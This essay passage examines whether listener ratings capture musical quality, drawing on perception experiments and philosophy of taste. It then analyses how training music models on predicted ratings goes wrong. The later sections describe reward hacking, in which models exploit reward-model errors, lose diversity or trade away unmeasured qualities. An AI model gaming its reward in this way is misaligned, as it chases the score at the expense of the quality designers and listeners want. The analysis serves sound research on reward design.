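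In an earlier experiment, *Does Formal Musical Structure Affect Perception of Musical Expressiveness?* (1996), Tillmann and Bigand used much shorter chunks. They divided recordings of piano pieces by Bach, Mozart and Schoenberg into 21 to 29 chunks of about six seconds each, then joined the chunks in reverse order, with the music within each chunk still running forwards. Twenty non-musicians heard the three originals and another 20 heard the reversed versions. Both groups rated the pieces on 29 scales, such as sad to joyful, unpleasant to pleasant and incoherent to coherent.

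Reversing the order of the chunks made no significant difference to the overall pattern of ratings for the Bach or the Mozart. It made a small one for the Schoenberg, although Tillmann and Bigand had expected the twelve-tone piece to be affected least. Ratings differed far more between the three composers than between the original and reversed versions. At the end, the researchers explained the reversal and asked participants which version they had heard. Only 43% of those who had heard the reversed versions said so.

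These results leave room for a modest effect of form. With 20 people in each group, a difference on one scale is statistically significant only if it reaches about two thirds of a standard deviation. Most of the scales also described the mood of the music, and a cheerful piece is likely to stay cheerful in any order. When people guessed which version they had heard, 77% of those who heard the originals said "original", compared with 57% of those who heard the reversals, so the reversed music may have sounded slightly wrong to some of them. In Karno and Konečni's experiment, too, the average ratings leaned towards Mozart's own order.

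Listeners did poorly in other experiments that tested their hearing of form more directly. The musicologist Nicholas Cook altered pieces so that they ended in the wrong key. Music students rated the altered versions lower for coherence and completeness only when the excerpt lasted about 30 seconds, and even then they didn't rate them lower for pleasure. Elizabeth West Marvin and Alexander Brinkman cut one-minute excerpts into quarters, shuffled them, and asked musicians whether the result began and ended in the same key. The musicians were right 55% of the time, close to guessing.

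Tillmann, Bigand and Madurell (1998), in *Local versus global processing of harmonic cadences*, asked people to put the two halves of short minuets in the most coherent order. Many got the order wrong when the first half closed firmly in a neighbouring key, because the close sounded like a final ending. They understood the cadence but missed that it was in the wrong key to end the piece.

*Conditions of Possibility of a Perceived Formal Rhetoric*, a review of theories and experiments on musical form, however, notes other data suggesting that listeners can represent large-scale structures in memory. Listeners could have this ability and still seldom use it when asked how pleasant the music is.

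A reward can only teach the policy about differences that show up in the ratings. Suppose listeners rate the well-ordered version of a piece 0.1 points higher on average, and individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2. It would take about 3,200 ratings of each version for that difference to be twice its standard error. The sound of the piano, or a good tune in the first ten seconds, may raise ratings by half a point, which would take only a hundred or so ratings of each version to detect. A reward model will probably learn those preferences long before it learns anything about form. If it averages its scores over ten-second windows, as a designer might do with Meta's enjoyment predictor, shuffling the windows will hardly change the result.

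The policy may still write music with some long-range form, because the base model learned from pieces that have it and the KL penalty discourages moving away from that model. But training on the ratings would do little to improve that form, or to preserve it when music with less of it scores higher.

### Hearing it again

Perhaps people need to know a piece before its form matters to them. Tillmann and Bigand raised this possibility because their listeners heard each piece only twice.

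Tan, Spackman and Peaslee (2006) tested something close to this in *The Effects of Repeated Exposure on Liking and Judgments of Musical Unity*. They played 74 people intact short piano pieces and patchworks made by joining excerpts from three different works. At first, people liked the intact pieces more and found them more unified. So listeners do notice some kinds of incoherence, at least when the material itself changes and not only its order.

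With repeated hearings, though, ratings of the patchworks rose steadily. People apparently got used to the joins and came to expect the march after the lullaby. If so, listeners' reports of unity partly reflect familiarity, and collecting ratings after the fifth hearing may make a policy's incoherent pieces look better.

Whether people come to like a piece more as they get to know it depends partly on how they listen. In *Liking and memory for musical stimuli as a function of exposure* (2004), Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner played music a varying number of times to people who either listened closely or did something else while it played. Those who listened incidentally gave higher ratings to music they had heard more often. Among those who listened closely, liking for the most realistic music rose at first and then fell. In at least one other experiment, however, liking was still rising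 after more than 20 hearings.

Rating a piece moment by moment with a slider demands close listening, so the people whose ratings train the model are the ones most likely to tire of the piece. But they usually hear it only once, before they start to tire of it. If one tune gets 7 on the first hearing and 5 on the tenth, and another gets 5 and then 7, ratings from a single hearing favour the first, though anyone who buys a recording would be better off with the second.

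Since repeated listening takes so long, a designer could collect repeated ratings for only a small sample of pieces and check whether ratings from the first hearing predict those from the tenth. If both sets of ratings rank the pieces in much the same order, one hearing is enough.

### Levinson and Kivy

This counts against ratings only if long-range form matters to the value of music. In *Music in the Moment* (1997), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson argues that it matters much less than theorists suppose. He calls his view concatenationism, from the Latin for linking in a chain, and bases it on *The Power of Sound* (1880) by the psychologist Edmund Gurney.

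According to Levinson, understanding a piece mainly means following each passage and hearing how it leads to the next. Listeners get their enjoyment from the successive parts, and the music's value depends wholly on how impressive those parts are and how convincingly each follows from the one before. Listeners don't need to know that a movement is in sonata form or keep its plan in mind. In a review of Levinson's book, the music theorist Justin London (1999) identifies two main arguments for this view. The first is that knowing a piece's plan does little to change how it sounds, and the second is that awareness of form is awareness of how the events are arranged, abstracted from the events themselves.

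Levinson accepts that people enjoy noticing the return of a theme. He calls this an intellectual satisfaction, weaker than the pleasure of following the music and dependent on it. A returning theme can also sound right to a listener who doesn't consciously notice the return, because it feels familiar.

London doubts that this is enough. A listener seems to need some sense of how a return helps close the piece to hear it as fitting rather than just familiar. Anyone with a basic understanding of a piece can also tell whether it is nearing its end, and it's hard to see how they could do that from the current passage and its neighbours alone. The experiments on keys and cadences weaken this objection, since listeners often couldn't tell whether the end was near.

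Peter Kivy, another philosopher of music, answered Levinson in 2001 by defending what both call architectonicism. In a review of Levinson's later essay collection, *Musical Concerns*, Gracyk defines this as the view that appreciating many works requires conscious awareness of their large-scale form. For Kivy, a listener who knows sonata form can hear the main theme's return *as* the recapitulation, the point where the movement returns to its opening material in the home key. He considers fitting what you hear to a form you know a properly musical pleasure, which a listener without the concept misses.

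The two sides also disagree about the philosopher Theodor Adorno's example of a man on the subway whistling a tune from Brahms's First Symphony. Levinson defends the man's way of enjoying Brahms. Gracyk replies that the tune gets part of its meaning from its place in the symphony and from Brahms's reworking of Beethoven, and that the whistler attends to neither.

Levinson has cited psychological experiments in support of his view, but Tillmann and Bigand's findings fit it less well than the researchers think. His account requires each passage to follow convincingly from the last, and reversing the chunks broke nearly every one of those connections, so the scrambled Mozart should have been clearly worse. Listeners gave it much the same ratings as the original, which suggests either that they care even less about succession than Levinson does, or that such ratings are too blunt to detect things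 that matter.

The experiments don't refute Kivy either, because his claim is about what full appreciation requires, and it could be true even if most people never achieve it. The result with music students is harder for him to explain, because they should have had the concepts he thinks a listener needs. He could reply that students who know about sonata form don't necessarily listen for it during an experiment.

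If Levinson is right, real-time ratings miss less than their critics suppose. He thinks what matters is the quality of each passage as it comes, heard in the light of what has just happened, and a slider records roughly that. He writes that the value of the total experience is "to a good approximation just the sum" of the values of its parts. Rozin and colleagues quote this line and argue that their data contradict it. But they measured what people remembered, and Levinson could reply that the value lies in the listening, whatever people remember afterwards. Adding up the readings would then be defensible, and the peak–end effect would be a fault of memory that designers should avoid copying.

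Levinson, however, is describing the experience of a suitably prepared listener, who knows the style and has usually heard the piece several times. A website visitor who hears 20 seconds of an unfamiliar clip doesn't meet these conditions.

Kivy's view would still allow some use of sliders, because the pleasure of recognising a recapitulation also comes at a particular moment. A listener who knows the form could push the slider up when the theme returns, so on Kivy's view the choice of raters matters at least as much as the choice of method. But a slider can't record a change of mind about music that has already passed. Someone who realises in the last bars of a fugue how much the composer has drawn from its plain opening theme can't go back and raise their rating of that theme.

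## Is a good composition anything more than one that listeners enjoy?

On most accounts of aesthetic value, a good composition is more than one that listeners enjoy, though often not by much. Even philosophers who think music's value lies entirely in the pleasure it gives rarely mean the pleasure an average person gets from a first hearing. Ratings measure quality itself only on the most sceptical view, where quality is nothing but each person's liking, and a sceptic still has to decide whose liking counts and when.

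### The power to please

Aesthetic hedonism is the view that a work's aesthetic value is its power to please people in a certain way. Van der Berg's *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics* describes it as the dominant theory in recent philosophy and close to common sense. It also explains how good things can have so little in common. *Aesthetic Value*, which defends the view, gives the examples of the Himalayas and Pythagoras's proof, which are alike only in how people's minds respond to them. If music works like this, we shouldn't expect to find its value by listing features of the notes, and the obvious approach is to ask listeners.

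But music with the power to please may not please listeners immediately. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a trial that asked patients how they felt ten seconds after swallowing it would find no effect. Hedonists therefore specify what kind of experience counts. A review of *Being for Beauty*, by Dominic Lopes, who opposes hedonism, limits the relevant pleasure to that of people who correctly understand the work. *Let's Be Liberal* requires an experience that is both correct and complete, and allows that nobody may have had it yet. Someone who hears ten seconds of a six-minute piece hasn't had a complete experience of it, and someone who mistakes a parody for a sincere love song hasn't had a correct one, however much they enjoyed it.

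Some admired music isn't pleasant at all, such as Penderecki's *Threnody to the Victims of Hiroshima*, in which 52 string instruments shriek and scrape. To account for painful art, many hedonists base aesthetic value on experiences that people find worthwhile, or value for their own sake, instead of on pleasure. A designer could do the same by asking raters "Was that worth hearing?" instead of "Did you enjoy it?"

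Van der Berg reports an objection from the philosopher James Shelley. If a piece is good because it's pleasant, nobody needs to ask what is good about pleasantness. But if it's good because it causes a despair that people value, we still want to know why they value it, and the reason might be something other than the experience, such as the truth about a war. Some critics conclude that hedonists reverse the explanation, and that good music deserves pleasure because it is already good. Ratings would then be at most evidence of quality, even if every listener were ideal.

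Pleasure can also disappear when people look for it. Van der Berg imagines a player in a drum circle who settles into a groove and then turns to savour the pleasure. This breaks the player's concentration and ends both the groove and the pleasure. Lopes uses such cases to argue that pleasure can't always be what motivates people. They are also a problem for the pleasure slider, because its users have to keep checking how much pleasure they feel.

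### Hume's true judges

The same piece can please one person and bore another, so a hedonist who wants a single verdict has to say whose pleasure counts. The philosopher David Hume gives the classic answer in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He agrees that beauty is a feeling and not a property of objects, but he thinks some qualities in objects naturally produce that feeling in people who are in a fit state to have it. He compares people who are not in that state to a man with a fever, who cannot judge flavours.

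Hume illustrates delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. In his account, true judges combine delicacy with good sense, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

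Most of the people who rate generated music fall well short of Hume's standard. His idea of practice includes going over the same work more than once, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" at first hides how its parts relate. He adds that some florid and superficial beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. MusicRL's users heard each clip for 20 seconds. StepFun's music experts come closer because they ranked a model's full songs, but the songs were new to them too.

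A designer could test raters for delicacy by slipping a wrong note into a recording and keeping only the people who notice. In Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste", two men pass a similar test when they taste leather and iron in a wine, and a key on a leather thong is later found in the barrel. The key proves that the men could taste leather and iron, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. Raters likewise need good ears to judge fine detail, but a hearing test can't show that those who pass it have better preferences.

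Hume's other evidence is the test of time. He argues that prejudice may make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleases them in Paris and London. The experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts gives some reason to doubt this evidence, because different songs became hits in different copies of the same market, and we can't rerun history to see whether Homer would last again. But the experiment didn't test whether songs stayed popular through changes of language, religion and government, as Homer's poems have.

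Hume also accepts that his standard can't settle every disagreement. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks it is pointless to ask which preference is right. When neither judge has a defect, the difference is blameless and no single verdict holds for both. Averaging the ratings of a twenty-year-old and a fifty-year-old would therefore be a mistake even if both were excellent judges.

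### Why should anyone else care?

Jerrold Levinson thinks the real problem with Hume's answer is explaining why the true judges' preferences should matter to anyone else. They may prefer a Bartók quartet to the songs you love, but you still get more pleasure from the songs.

Levinson answers by starting from masterpieces, works that have stood the test of time across cultures. People who can fully appreciate those works have shown they can get the most out of art, so their preferences are good evidence about which other works could give you a better experience than you're having now. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* develops this into the view that people want a standard of taste because it predicts what will please them most.

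The forecast holds only for people who will make the effort to listen carefully. Say you rate your enjoyment of the songs at 7 and the quartet at 3. After a year of careful listening, you might rate the quartet at 9 and the songs at 5. You gain if you put in the year, but if you never do, your enjoyment of the quartet stays at 3. Hume himself recognizes the drop in the songs. He says that only a person used to "superior beauties" would find a common ballad harsh, so training takes away some pleasures as it adds others.

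The right raters for a music model therefore depend on whether its audience is willing to become more like the judges. A policy trained on the judges' ratings would serve people who are willing, and would give everyone else music they enjoy less. Levinson later also worried that people who all became ideal critics would lose their individual tastes. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* rejects his solutions and suggests that the problem may not be genuine. A single policy trained on one joint verdict would produce some of that sameness even if nobody became a critic.

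The philosopher Mohan Matthen offers a compromise. According to van der Berg, Matthen ties music's value to the culture in which people learned to listen, so each tradition has its own standard and none applies to all music.

### Resistance and groove

In a 1959 essay on value and greatness, later a chapter of *Music, the Arts, and Ideas* (1967), the music theorist Leonard Meyer proposed a standard that depends more on how the music unfolds. In his theory, a chord or phrase leads the listener to expect a particular continuation, which the composer can supply immediately or delay with obstacles. The obstacles create uncertainty, and overcoming them gives the continuation its force when it arrives. By this standard, the best music delays what listeners expect and then provides it.

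If this is right, the composer may be doing best in the tense build-ups where listeners move a pleasure slider down, and only listeners who know the style well enough to form the expectations will enjoy the resolution.

Meyer went further and treated willingness to wait as a sign of maturity. He called music that satisfies expectations quickly "primitive" and dismissed popular songs on similar grounds. *Music Theory's White Racial Frame*, a post on the blog Helping You Harmonise, quotes these passages and objects that Meyer used a good theory of musical meaning to claim cultural superiority. It also notes that he ranked Beethoven's Ninth as "great" but Debussy's *Prélude à l'après-midi d'un faune* as only "excellent".

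Keil (1966), in *Motion and Feeling through Music*, tested the theory against jazz. Some drummers play "on top" of the pulse, almost ahead of it, while others "lay back" and strike slightly late. Either way, the pull against the pulse creates the drive that makes people tap their feet. A drummer who plays four plain strokes to a bar can be "dull as dishwater syntactically but electrifying as a part of process". Listeners feel this pleasure the whole time, and a fan who doesn't feel like moving starts to doubt the band.

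Keil concludes that critics need two sets of criteria, one for how a piece fits together and another for how it moves. Like Meyer, he still values tension, and he says that jazz is better the more tension it has, but he drops Meyer's idea of delayed gratification. He points out that every culture requires people to put off some gratifications, so there is little support for linking delay to maturity.

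Neither theory fits all music made for trance or valued for its simplicity. A club track that removes the beat for a minute and then brings it back fits Meyer's theory well. But some dancers want a loop that barely changes for ten minutes, and a parent wants a lullaby with no surprises. Meyer could call such music poor, but he would be judging it by a goal it wasn't made to meet. Overcoming resistance seems to be one source of musical value among several.

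Real-time ratings should work better for groove than for a symphony, since listeners can enjoy a groove right away. But the reward model's input has to include the details that matter to groove, such as fine timing. Gwern's tunes were in ABC notation, which can't show a cymbal stroke that arrives a few hundredths of a second late.

### Music that changes the listener

Hearing a piece can change what a person enjoys later. Brielmann and Dayan (2021), in *Introducing a computational model of aesthetic value*, include this in a work's value. They assume that the brain keeps a statistical model of the sights and sounds it meets, and that aesthetic value comes from two sources:

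- The immediate reward is how easily the listener processes the piece. It equals the log probability of the piece under the listener's current model, much like the quantity that likelihood training raises for a base model.
- The change in expected future reward is how much hearing the piece improves the fit between the listener's model and what they expect to hear over the long term. Brielmann and Dayan measure the misfit with the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that gives the KL penalty its name.

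Take a single feature, the complexity of the harmony, and let all the distributions be bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out constants, the two quantities are

immediate reward = −½(s − μ)²

value of the listener's state = −½(m − μ)²

where s is the piece's complexity, μ is what the listener is used to and m is what they expect to hear in future. Suppose a listener is used to plain harmony (μ = 0) but expects to hear a lot of jazz (m = 4), and each hearing moves μ a tenth of the way towards s. With a weight of 3 on the change in the listener's state, three pieces compare as follows.

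| Piece | Immediate reward | Change in state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As plain as usual (s = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Richer (s = 2) | −2 | +0.78 | +0.34 |
| Plainer than usual (s = −2) | −2 | −0.82 | −4.46 |

The richer and the plainer piece are equally unfamiliar, but only the richer one prepares the listener for jazz. Its total value rises from 0.34 on the first hearing to 0.42 on the fourth, then falls to 0.34 on the tenth and 0.15 on the twentieth, because the piece gets easier to process but the listener has less left to learn from it. This reproduces the familiar pattern in which listeners like a piece more at first and then get bored.

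In the model, people feel the expected improvement as a reward now, so even a momentary rating should include this future benefit. But it can't include a benefit that the listener doesn't foresee. For a listener who expects to go on hearing plain harmony (m = 0), the richer piece totals −2.06, even if it leads them to fall in love with jazz a year later.

In their talk *A computational model of aesthetic value* (2021), Brielmann and Dayan assume that what people expect to hear stays stable. That's reasonable in an experiment, but it could be false if a music model supplied much of what people hear. Listeners' expectations would then move towards the model's output, and its music would become easier to process even if the model composed no better.

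The evidence for the model comes mostly from vision. *Developing a comprehensive model of aesthetic choice* (2023), a project report published by the German research funder DFG, says that a simple version predicted a participant's liking ratings for pictures of dogs better than other participants' ratings did. This version predicted best when given the true order of the trials, as expected if people learn along the way. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* adds that the theory covers sensory pleasure but not content such as theme or plot, so it would miss much of what people value in a protest song.

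### If quality is only liking

Hume gives a strong version of the sceptic's case before he argues against it. The sceptic holds that "all sentiment is right" because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. A thousand people can have a thousand different feelings about the same tune without any of them being mistaken. On this view, a composition has no hidden quality for ratings to miss. A rating is a noisy measurement of the target, and MusicRL's 300,000 choices are better evidence than any critic's opinion.

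Hume replies that nobody takes this view seriously in extreme cases. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal, or John Bunyan as Joseph Addison's, would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain. His second example is weaker now, since Bunyan's *Pilgrim's Progress* has at least as high a reputation as Addison's essays. The sceptic can add that wide agreement about Milton only means that many people like the same thing.

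But liking changes, even within one person. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* reports that people's preferences among pictures were only modestly consistent over two weeks, though better than chance. A sceptic who wants to train a model therefore has to combine many likings into one number:

quality = sum of (weight × liking), over every listener and every hearing

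On the sceptic's own principles, nothing in the music determines how much weight each hearing should get. A company that sells advertising jingles might put most of the weight on the first hearing, while a record label might put it on the twentieth. The strictest version of the view, which van der Berg calls basic hedonism, ties value to one person at one time. On that version, an average rating isn't the quality of the piece for anybody.

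A sceptic can still object to some biases. Listeners who choose the louder of two clips really do like it more at that moment, but at home they set the volume themselves, so the preference doesn't predict what they will like there. By contrast, if listeners will see an AI label whenever they play the music, their lower liking for labelled music is part of the target, and hiding the label during rating makes the measurement worse.

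### Dance, ritual and work

Much music is made for purposes other than sitting and listening. Hume says that every work of art has a purpose and is better or worse depending on how well it serves that purpose. A hauling song has to keep a crew pulling together, dance music has to make people dance, and a ritual chant may have to follow a fixed form whether or not anyone finds it pretty. Sacred Harp singers sit in a hollow square, facing one another, and sing mainly for themselves. A stranger's rating of the recording is weak evidence of how good the singing was for the people in the square.

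Meyer thought such close ties to ritual and labour restricted music's aesthetic content. Keil replies that the restriction may lie in the critics' idea of the aesthetic, and asks why they don't develop an aesthetic for the body. Lopes's alternative to hedonism is somewhat similar, since it places aesthetic reasons inside particular practices, each with its own norms.

Expertise in one practice may not carry over to another. The Helping You Harmonise post describes how its writer, who has a doctorate in music, examined an ethnomusicology thesis. She could assess the scholarship but couldn't tell whether the performers' peers would call the field recordings excellent or mediocre. A general panel of music experts would have the same difficulty with any tradition they hadn't learned.

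When a piece of music has a purpose, measuring how well it serves that purpose is sometimes better than asking listeners to rate it. A researcher can count how many people dance to a dance track, or time how long a baby takes to fall asleep to a lullaby. These measures are still proxies, because people also dance when their friends do and babies also fall asleep when they're tired.

### Which criticisms survive

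Three common criticisms of ratings are that they average different tastes, come from a single hearing and come from untrained listeners. How much each matters depends on one's view of what makes a composition good.

| What quality is | Averaging different tastes | One hearing | Untrained listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's liking | A fault if one score must serve everyone | A fault if people will replay the piece | No fault |
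| What Hume's judges enjoy | A fault where differences are blameless | A fault | A fault |
| Resistance overcome (Meyer) | Little harm among people who know the style | A fault if they can't yet follow the piece | A fault if they don't know the style |
| Ease now plus learning (Brielmann and Dayan) | A fault, because listeners start from different states | A fault | No fault if they are the intended audience |
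| Fitness for a purpose | A fault if groups use the music differently | Depends on the use | A fault if they are outsiders to the practice |

Random noise in the ratings, a preference for loudness that disappears once the comparison ends, and the reward model's errors in predicting ratings are all faults on any view, including the sceptic's.

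## Why can music get worse while its predicted rating rises?

Music can get worse while its predicted rating rises because training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including music it overrates and music that scores higher by sacrificing qualities the score doesn't measure. Whether this happens depends largely on the kind of error in the reward. If the reward is merely noisy, training usually still improves the music, but more slowly than the scores suggest.

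### A piano model tuned on predicted enjoyment

Jonason and colleagues saw both the benefit and the danger of training on predicted ratings when they tuned their piano model, SMART, with Meta's enjoyment predictor. Their main run lasted 200 training steps and took 50 minutes on one graphics card. Fourteen researchers from a computer science department then rated ten-second clips from the base and tuned models without knowing which was which. The base model's clips averaged about 4.1 out of ten, and the tuned model's averaged 1.22 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.83).

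Some of that gain probably came from filling gaps. The base model sometimes wrote only a few notes or left whole beats empty. After tuning, a typical clip had around 70 notes, the empty beats were gone, and the playing covered a wider range of pitch and loudness. People who hear only ten seconds of piano presumably prefer little of it to be silent.

The predictor is part of Audiobox Aesthetics. In *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (Tjandra, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 158 raters scored about 97,000 clips, with three ratings per clip. A third of the clips were music, and the rest were speech and sound effects. Separate scores cover enjoyment, production quality, production complexity and usefulness as source material. The program splits audio longer than ten seconds into ten-second windows and averages their scores.

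The predicted enjoyment correlated at 0.66 with ten trained listeners' enjoyment ratings of 500 music clips, 400 of them generated. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that the predictor would have done better if its training data had included synthetic audio. *CoTTAGE* (2026) reports that none of the four Audiobox scores correlated strongly with people's overall ratings of audio generated from text descriptions.

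Jonason and colleagues also scored excerpts of real piano performances, along with silence and white noise.

| Ten-second excerpt | Enjoyment | Production quality |
|---|---|---|
| Chopin waltz, played by Vladimir Ashkenazy | 7.60 | 7.50 |
| Oscar Peterson, "Someone to Watch Over Me" | 7.48 | 7.70 |
| Mozart sonata, played by Ingrid Haebler | 6.95 | 6.71 |
| Conlon Nancarrow, study for player piano | 6.40 | 7.88 |
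| John Cage, sonata for prepared piano | 5.96 | 7.75 |
| Silence | 3.24 | 6.74 |
| White noise | 2.37 | 4.79 |

The tuned model's clips often got higher enjoyment scores than the real performances. Jonason and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of the predictor, not to their small model playing better than Ashkenazy. The predictor even scored silence slightly higher for production quality than Haebler's Mozart. Few of the rated clips can have been silent, so the predictor was extrapolating.

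The researchers then trained two more models for 1,000 steps, one with the same KL penalty and one with none. Predicted enjoyment rose further and diversity collapsed. When they overlaid the opening bars of 1,000 outputs, patterns stood out because the pieces shared the same notes in the same places. They report no listening test of these models, so we know the outputs became alike, but not whether individual clips sounded worse.

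### Weak correlation

A reward that only loosely tracks quality does surprisingly little harm on its own. In a simple model, every piece has a reward and a true quality, both following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two correlate at 0.3. Such a reward puts two random pieces in the right order about 60% of the time, which is roughly how often MusicRL's reward model predicted a user's choice.

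The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, which means generating n pieces and keeping the one with the highest score. The best of 100 averages 2.5 on the proxy, and its expected quality is 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75. With 10,000 pieces, the winner averages 3.85 on the proxy and 1.16 on quality. The score overestimates quality by a growing margin, but quality keeps rising. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this overestimate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

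Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign form of the law. They prove that when the distributions are bell curves, the correlation between score and quality weakens among the highest-scoring pieces, even when their average quality keeps rising. In the example, the correlation falls from 0.3 overall to about 0.1 within the top 1%. A developer who played only those pieces to listeners might well conclude the reward was useless, even though selecting by it had raised average quality by 0.8 standard deviations.

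### Competing features

A strong correlation, meanwhile, guarantees less than it seems to. Let a piece's quality depend on its local appeal, a, and its form, f. The two compete, because a bar spent preparing the return of a theme isn't available for another hook. Say that f = 1 − a and

quality = 4af

so that a piece needs some of both, and the best possible quality is 1. If the reward measures only local appeal, as a scorer limited to ten seconds more or less has to, training pushes a upwards. Moving a from 0.3 to 0.5 raises quality from 0.84 to 1. Moving it on to 1 brings quality down to 0, and the reward rises the whole way.

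If we test this reward before training, on a base model whose pieces have a local appeal between 0.2 and 0.4, it ranks every pair of pieces correctly, because quality rises from 0.64 to 0.96 over that range. Training on it still ruins the music, whereas training on the reward with a correlation of 0.3 did not.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a designer cares about several attributes but rewards only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. If optimisation converges, every unrewarded attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 for each, a total of 20. If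 no value can go below zero, rewarding only the first two leads to about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the others, a total of 14.1.

The first theorem shows that there is a loss, but not necessarily an unlimited one. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward eventually makes the designer worse off without limit. Gains in the rewarded attributes must be unable to make up indefinitely for losses in the others, and an attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough. The quality of a three-minute piano piece probably can't fall without limit, so the first theorem is more relevant to music.

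The example also depends on a trade-off between local appeal and large-scale form, which a weak model may not face yet. SMART's base model left silent beats, and filling them did not harm the form. Local appeal and form can improve together until the easy gains run out, after which improving one makes the other worse. This would explain why early training often helps even when the reward is incomplete. If Levinson is right that large-scale form matters little, the example is much weaker, though "form" could stand for anything else that scores for ten-second clips don't capture.

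Audio researchers have measured a similar trade-off. In *SCORE* (2025), choosing among generated clips by Audiobox's production-quality score alone raised all the Audiobox scores by about 10%. But on a measure not used for selection, the chosen clips fit their text descriptions less well than unselected clips did.

Diversity is another missing attribute, because a score for one clip can't depend on whether the model's last hundred clips were the same.

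### Errors that search finds

Even a reward that leaves nothing out can contain mistakes, and optimisation selects for them. Suppose that one piece in 10,000 contains a quirk, such as a buzz, that makes the reward model output a score of 10 regardless of the piece's quality. The buzzing pieces are of average quality, and all the others follow the earlier pattern, with a correlation of 0.3. Best-of-n selection then gives these averages.

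| Pieces to choose from | Score of the winner | Quality of the winner | Quality if no piece buzzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 0.43 | 1.16 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.00 | 1.32 |

Quality rises, peaks and falls back to where it started, while the predicted rating keeps rising. If the buzzing pieces were worse than average, the piece with the highest predicted rating would end up worse than one picked at random. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, because the buzzing pieces barely change the overall correlation and a random sample of 2,000 pieces has an 82% chance of containing no buzzing pieces.

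Reinforcement learning searches harder than this because once the policy produces a piece with the buzz, training makes similar pieces more likely. TuneJury's higher scores for voice-like noises were an error of this kind, as was the reward model's failure to penalize Gwern's endlessly repeating tunes. The accompaniment system in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) also hacked its reward when researchers removed the rule-based part.

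These errors are most common where the reward model has seen little data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains that strong optimisation leads to outputs of kinds that the reward model's training examples barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. In text, the classic example is length. If longer answers are better in all the rated examples, a reward model can learn that longer is always better, and training then makes answers longer than is useful. Something similar could happen to a piano model if the higher-rated clips happened to contain more notes.

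Errors in predicted ratings do the most harm when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so rare errors can be enormous. When errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 100 averages 2.5 and the largest of 10,000 averages 3.85. With a heavy tail in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x², those averages are about 18 and 177. If quality follows a bell curve, it varies too little to compete with errors that size. The winner of a large search is then almost always the piece with the biggest error, and if errors are unrelated to quality, its quality is no better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimising a measure ends up useless or harmful depends critically on the tail of the error distribution.

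### How much the KL penalty allows

A KL penalty is supposed to prevent such accidents by keeping the policy near the base model. How well it does so depends on β. The formula that DPO starts from gives the best policy for any β, and its proof is short. Summed over all possible pieces y, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where π_ref is now the base model. In DPO's formula, the policy π\* multiplies each piece's base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results, so r(y) = β·log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective makes the base model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

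J(π) = β·log Z − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π\*(y))

The last sum is the divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The first term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

Under this formula, a pattern with a small reward advantage can come to dominate the model's output. Suppose 10% of the base model's pieces open with a rolled chord, and this opening adds one point of reward. With β at 1, its weight grows from 0.1 to 0.1 × 2.72, or 0.27, against 0.9 for everything else, so its share rises to 23%. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, about 148, and the share rises to 94%.

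Jonason and colleagues set β at 0.04, which makes the multiplier about 72 billion. At the optimum, a pattern that the base model writes once in a billion pieces would appear in 99% of the trained model's pieces. This calculation is rough because their algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of clips. But since the main model trained for only 200 steps, well short of the optimum, it suggests that stopping early did more than the penalty to keep that model's output varied. The run that kept the penalty and continued to 1,000 steps also lost diversity.

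Without any penalty, the best policy is to produce the single highest-scoring piece every time, even if the reward measures each piece's quality perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, because every piece the base model could write keeps some probability. This is not very reassuring, since a model that opens 94% of its pieces with the same rolled chord also leaves every alternative some probability.

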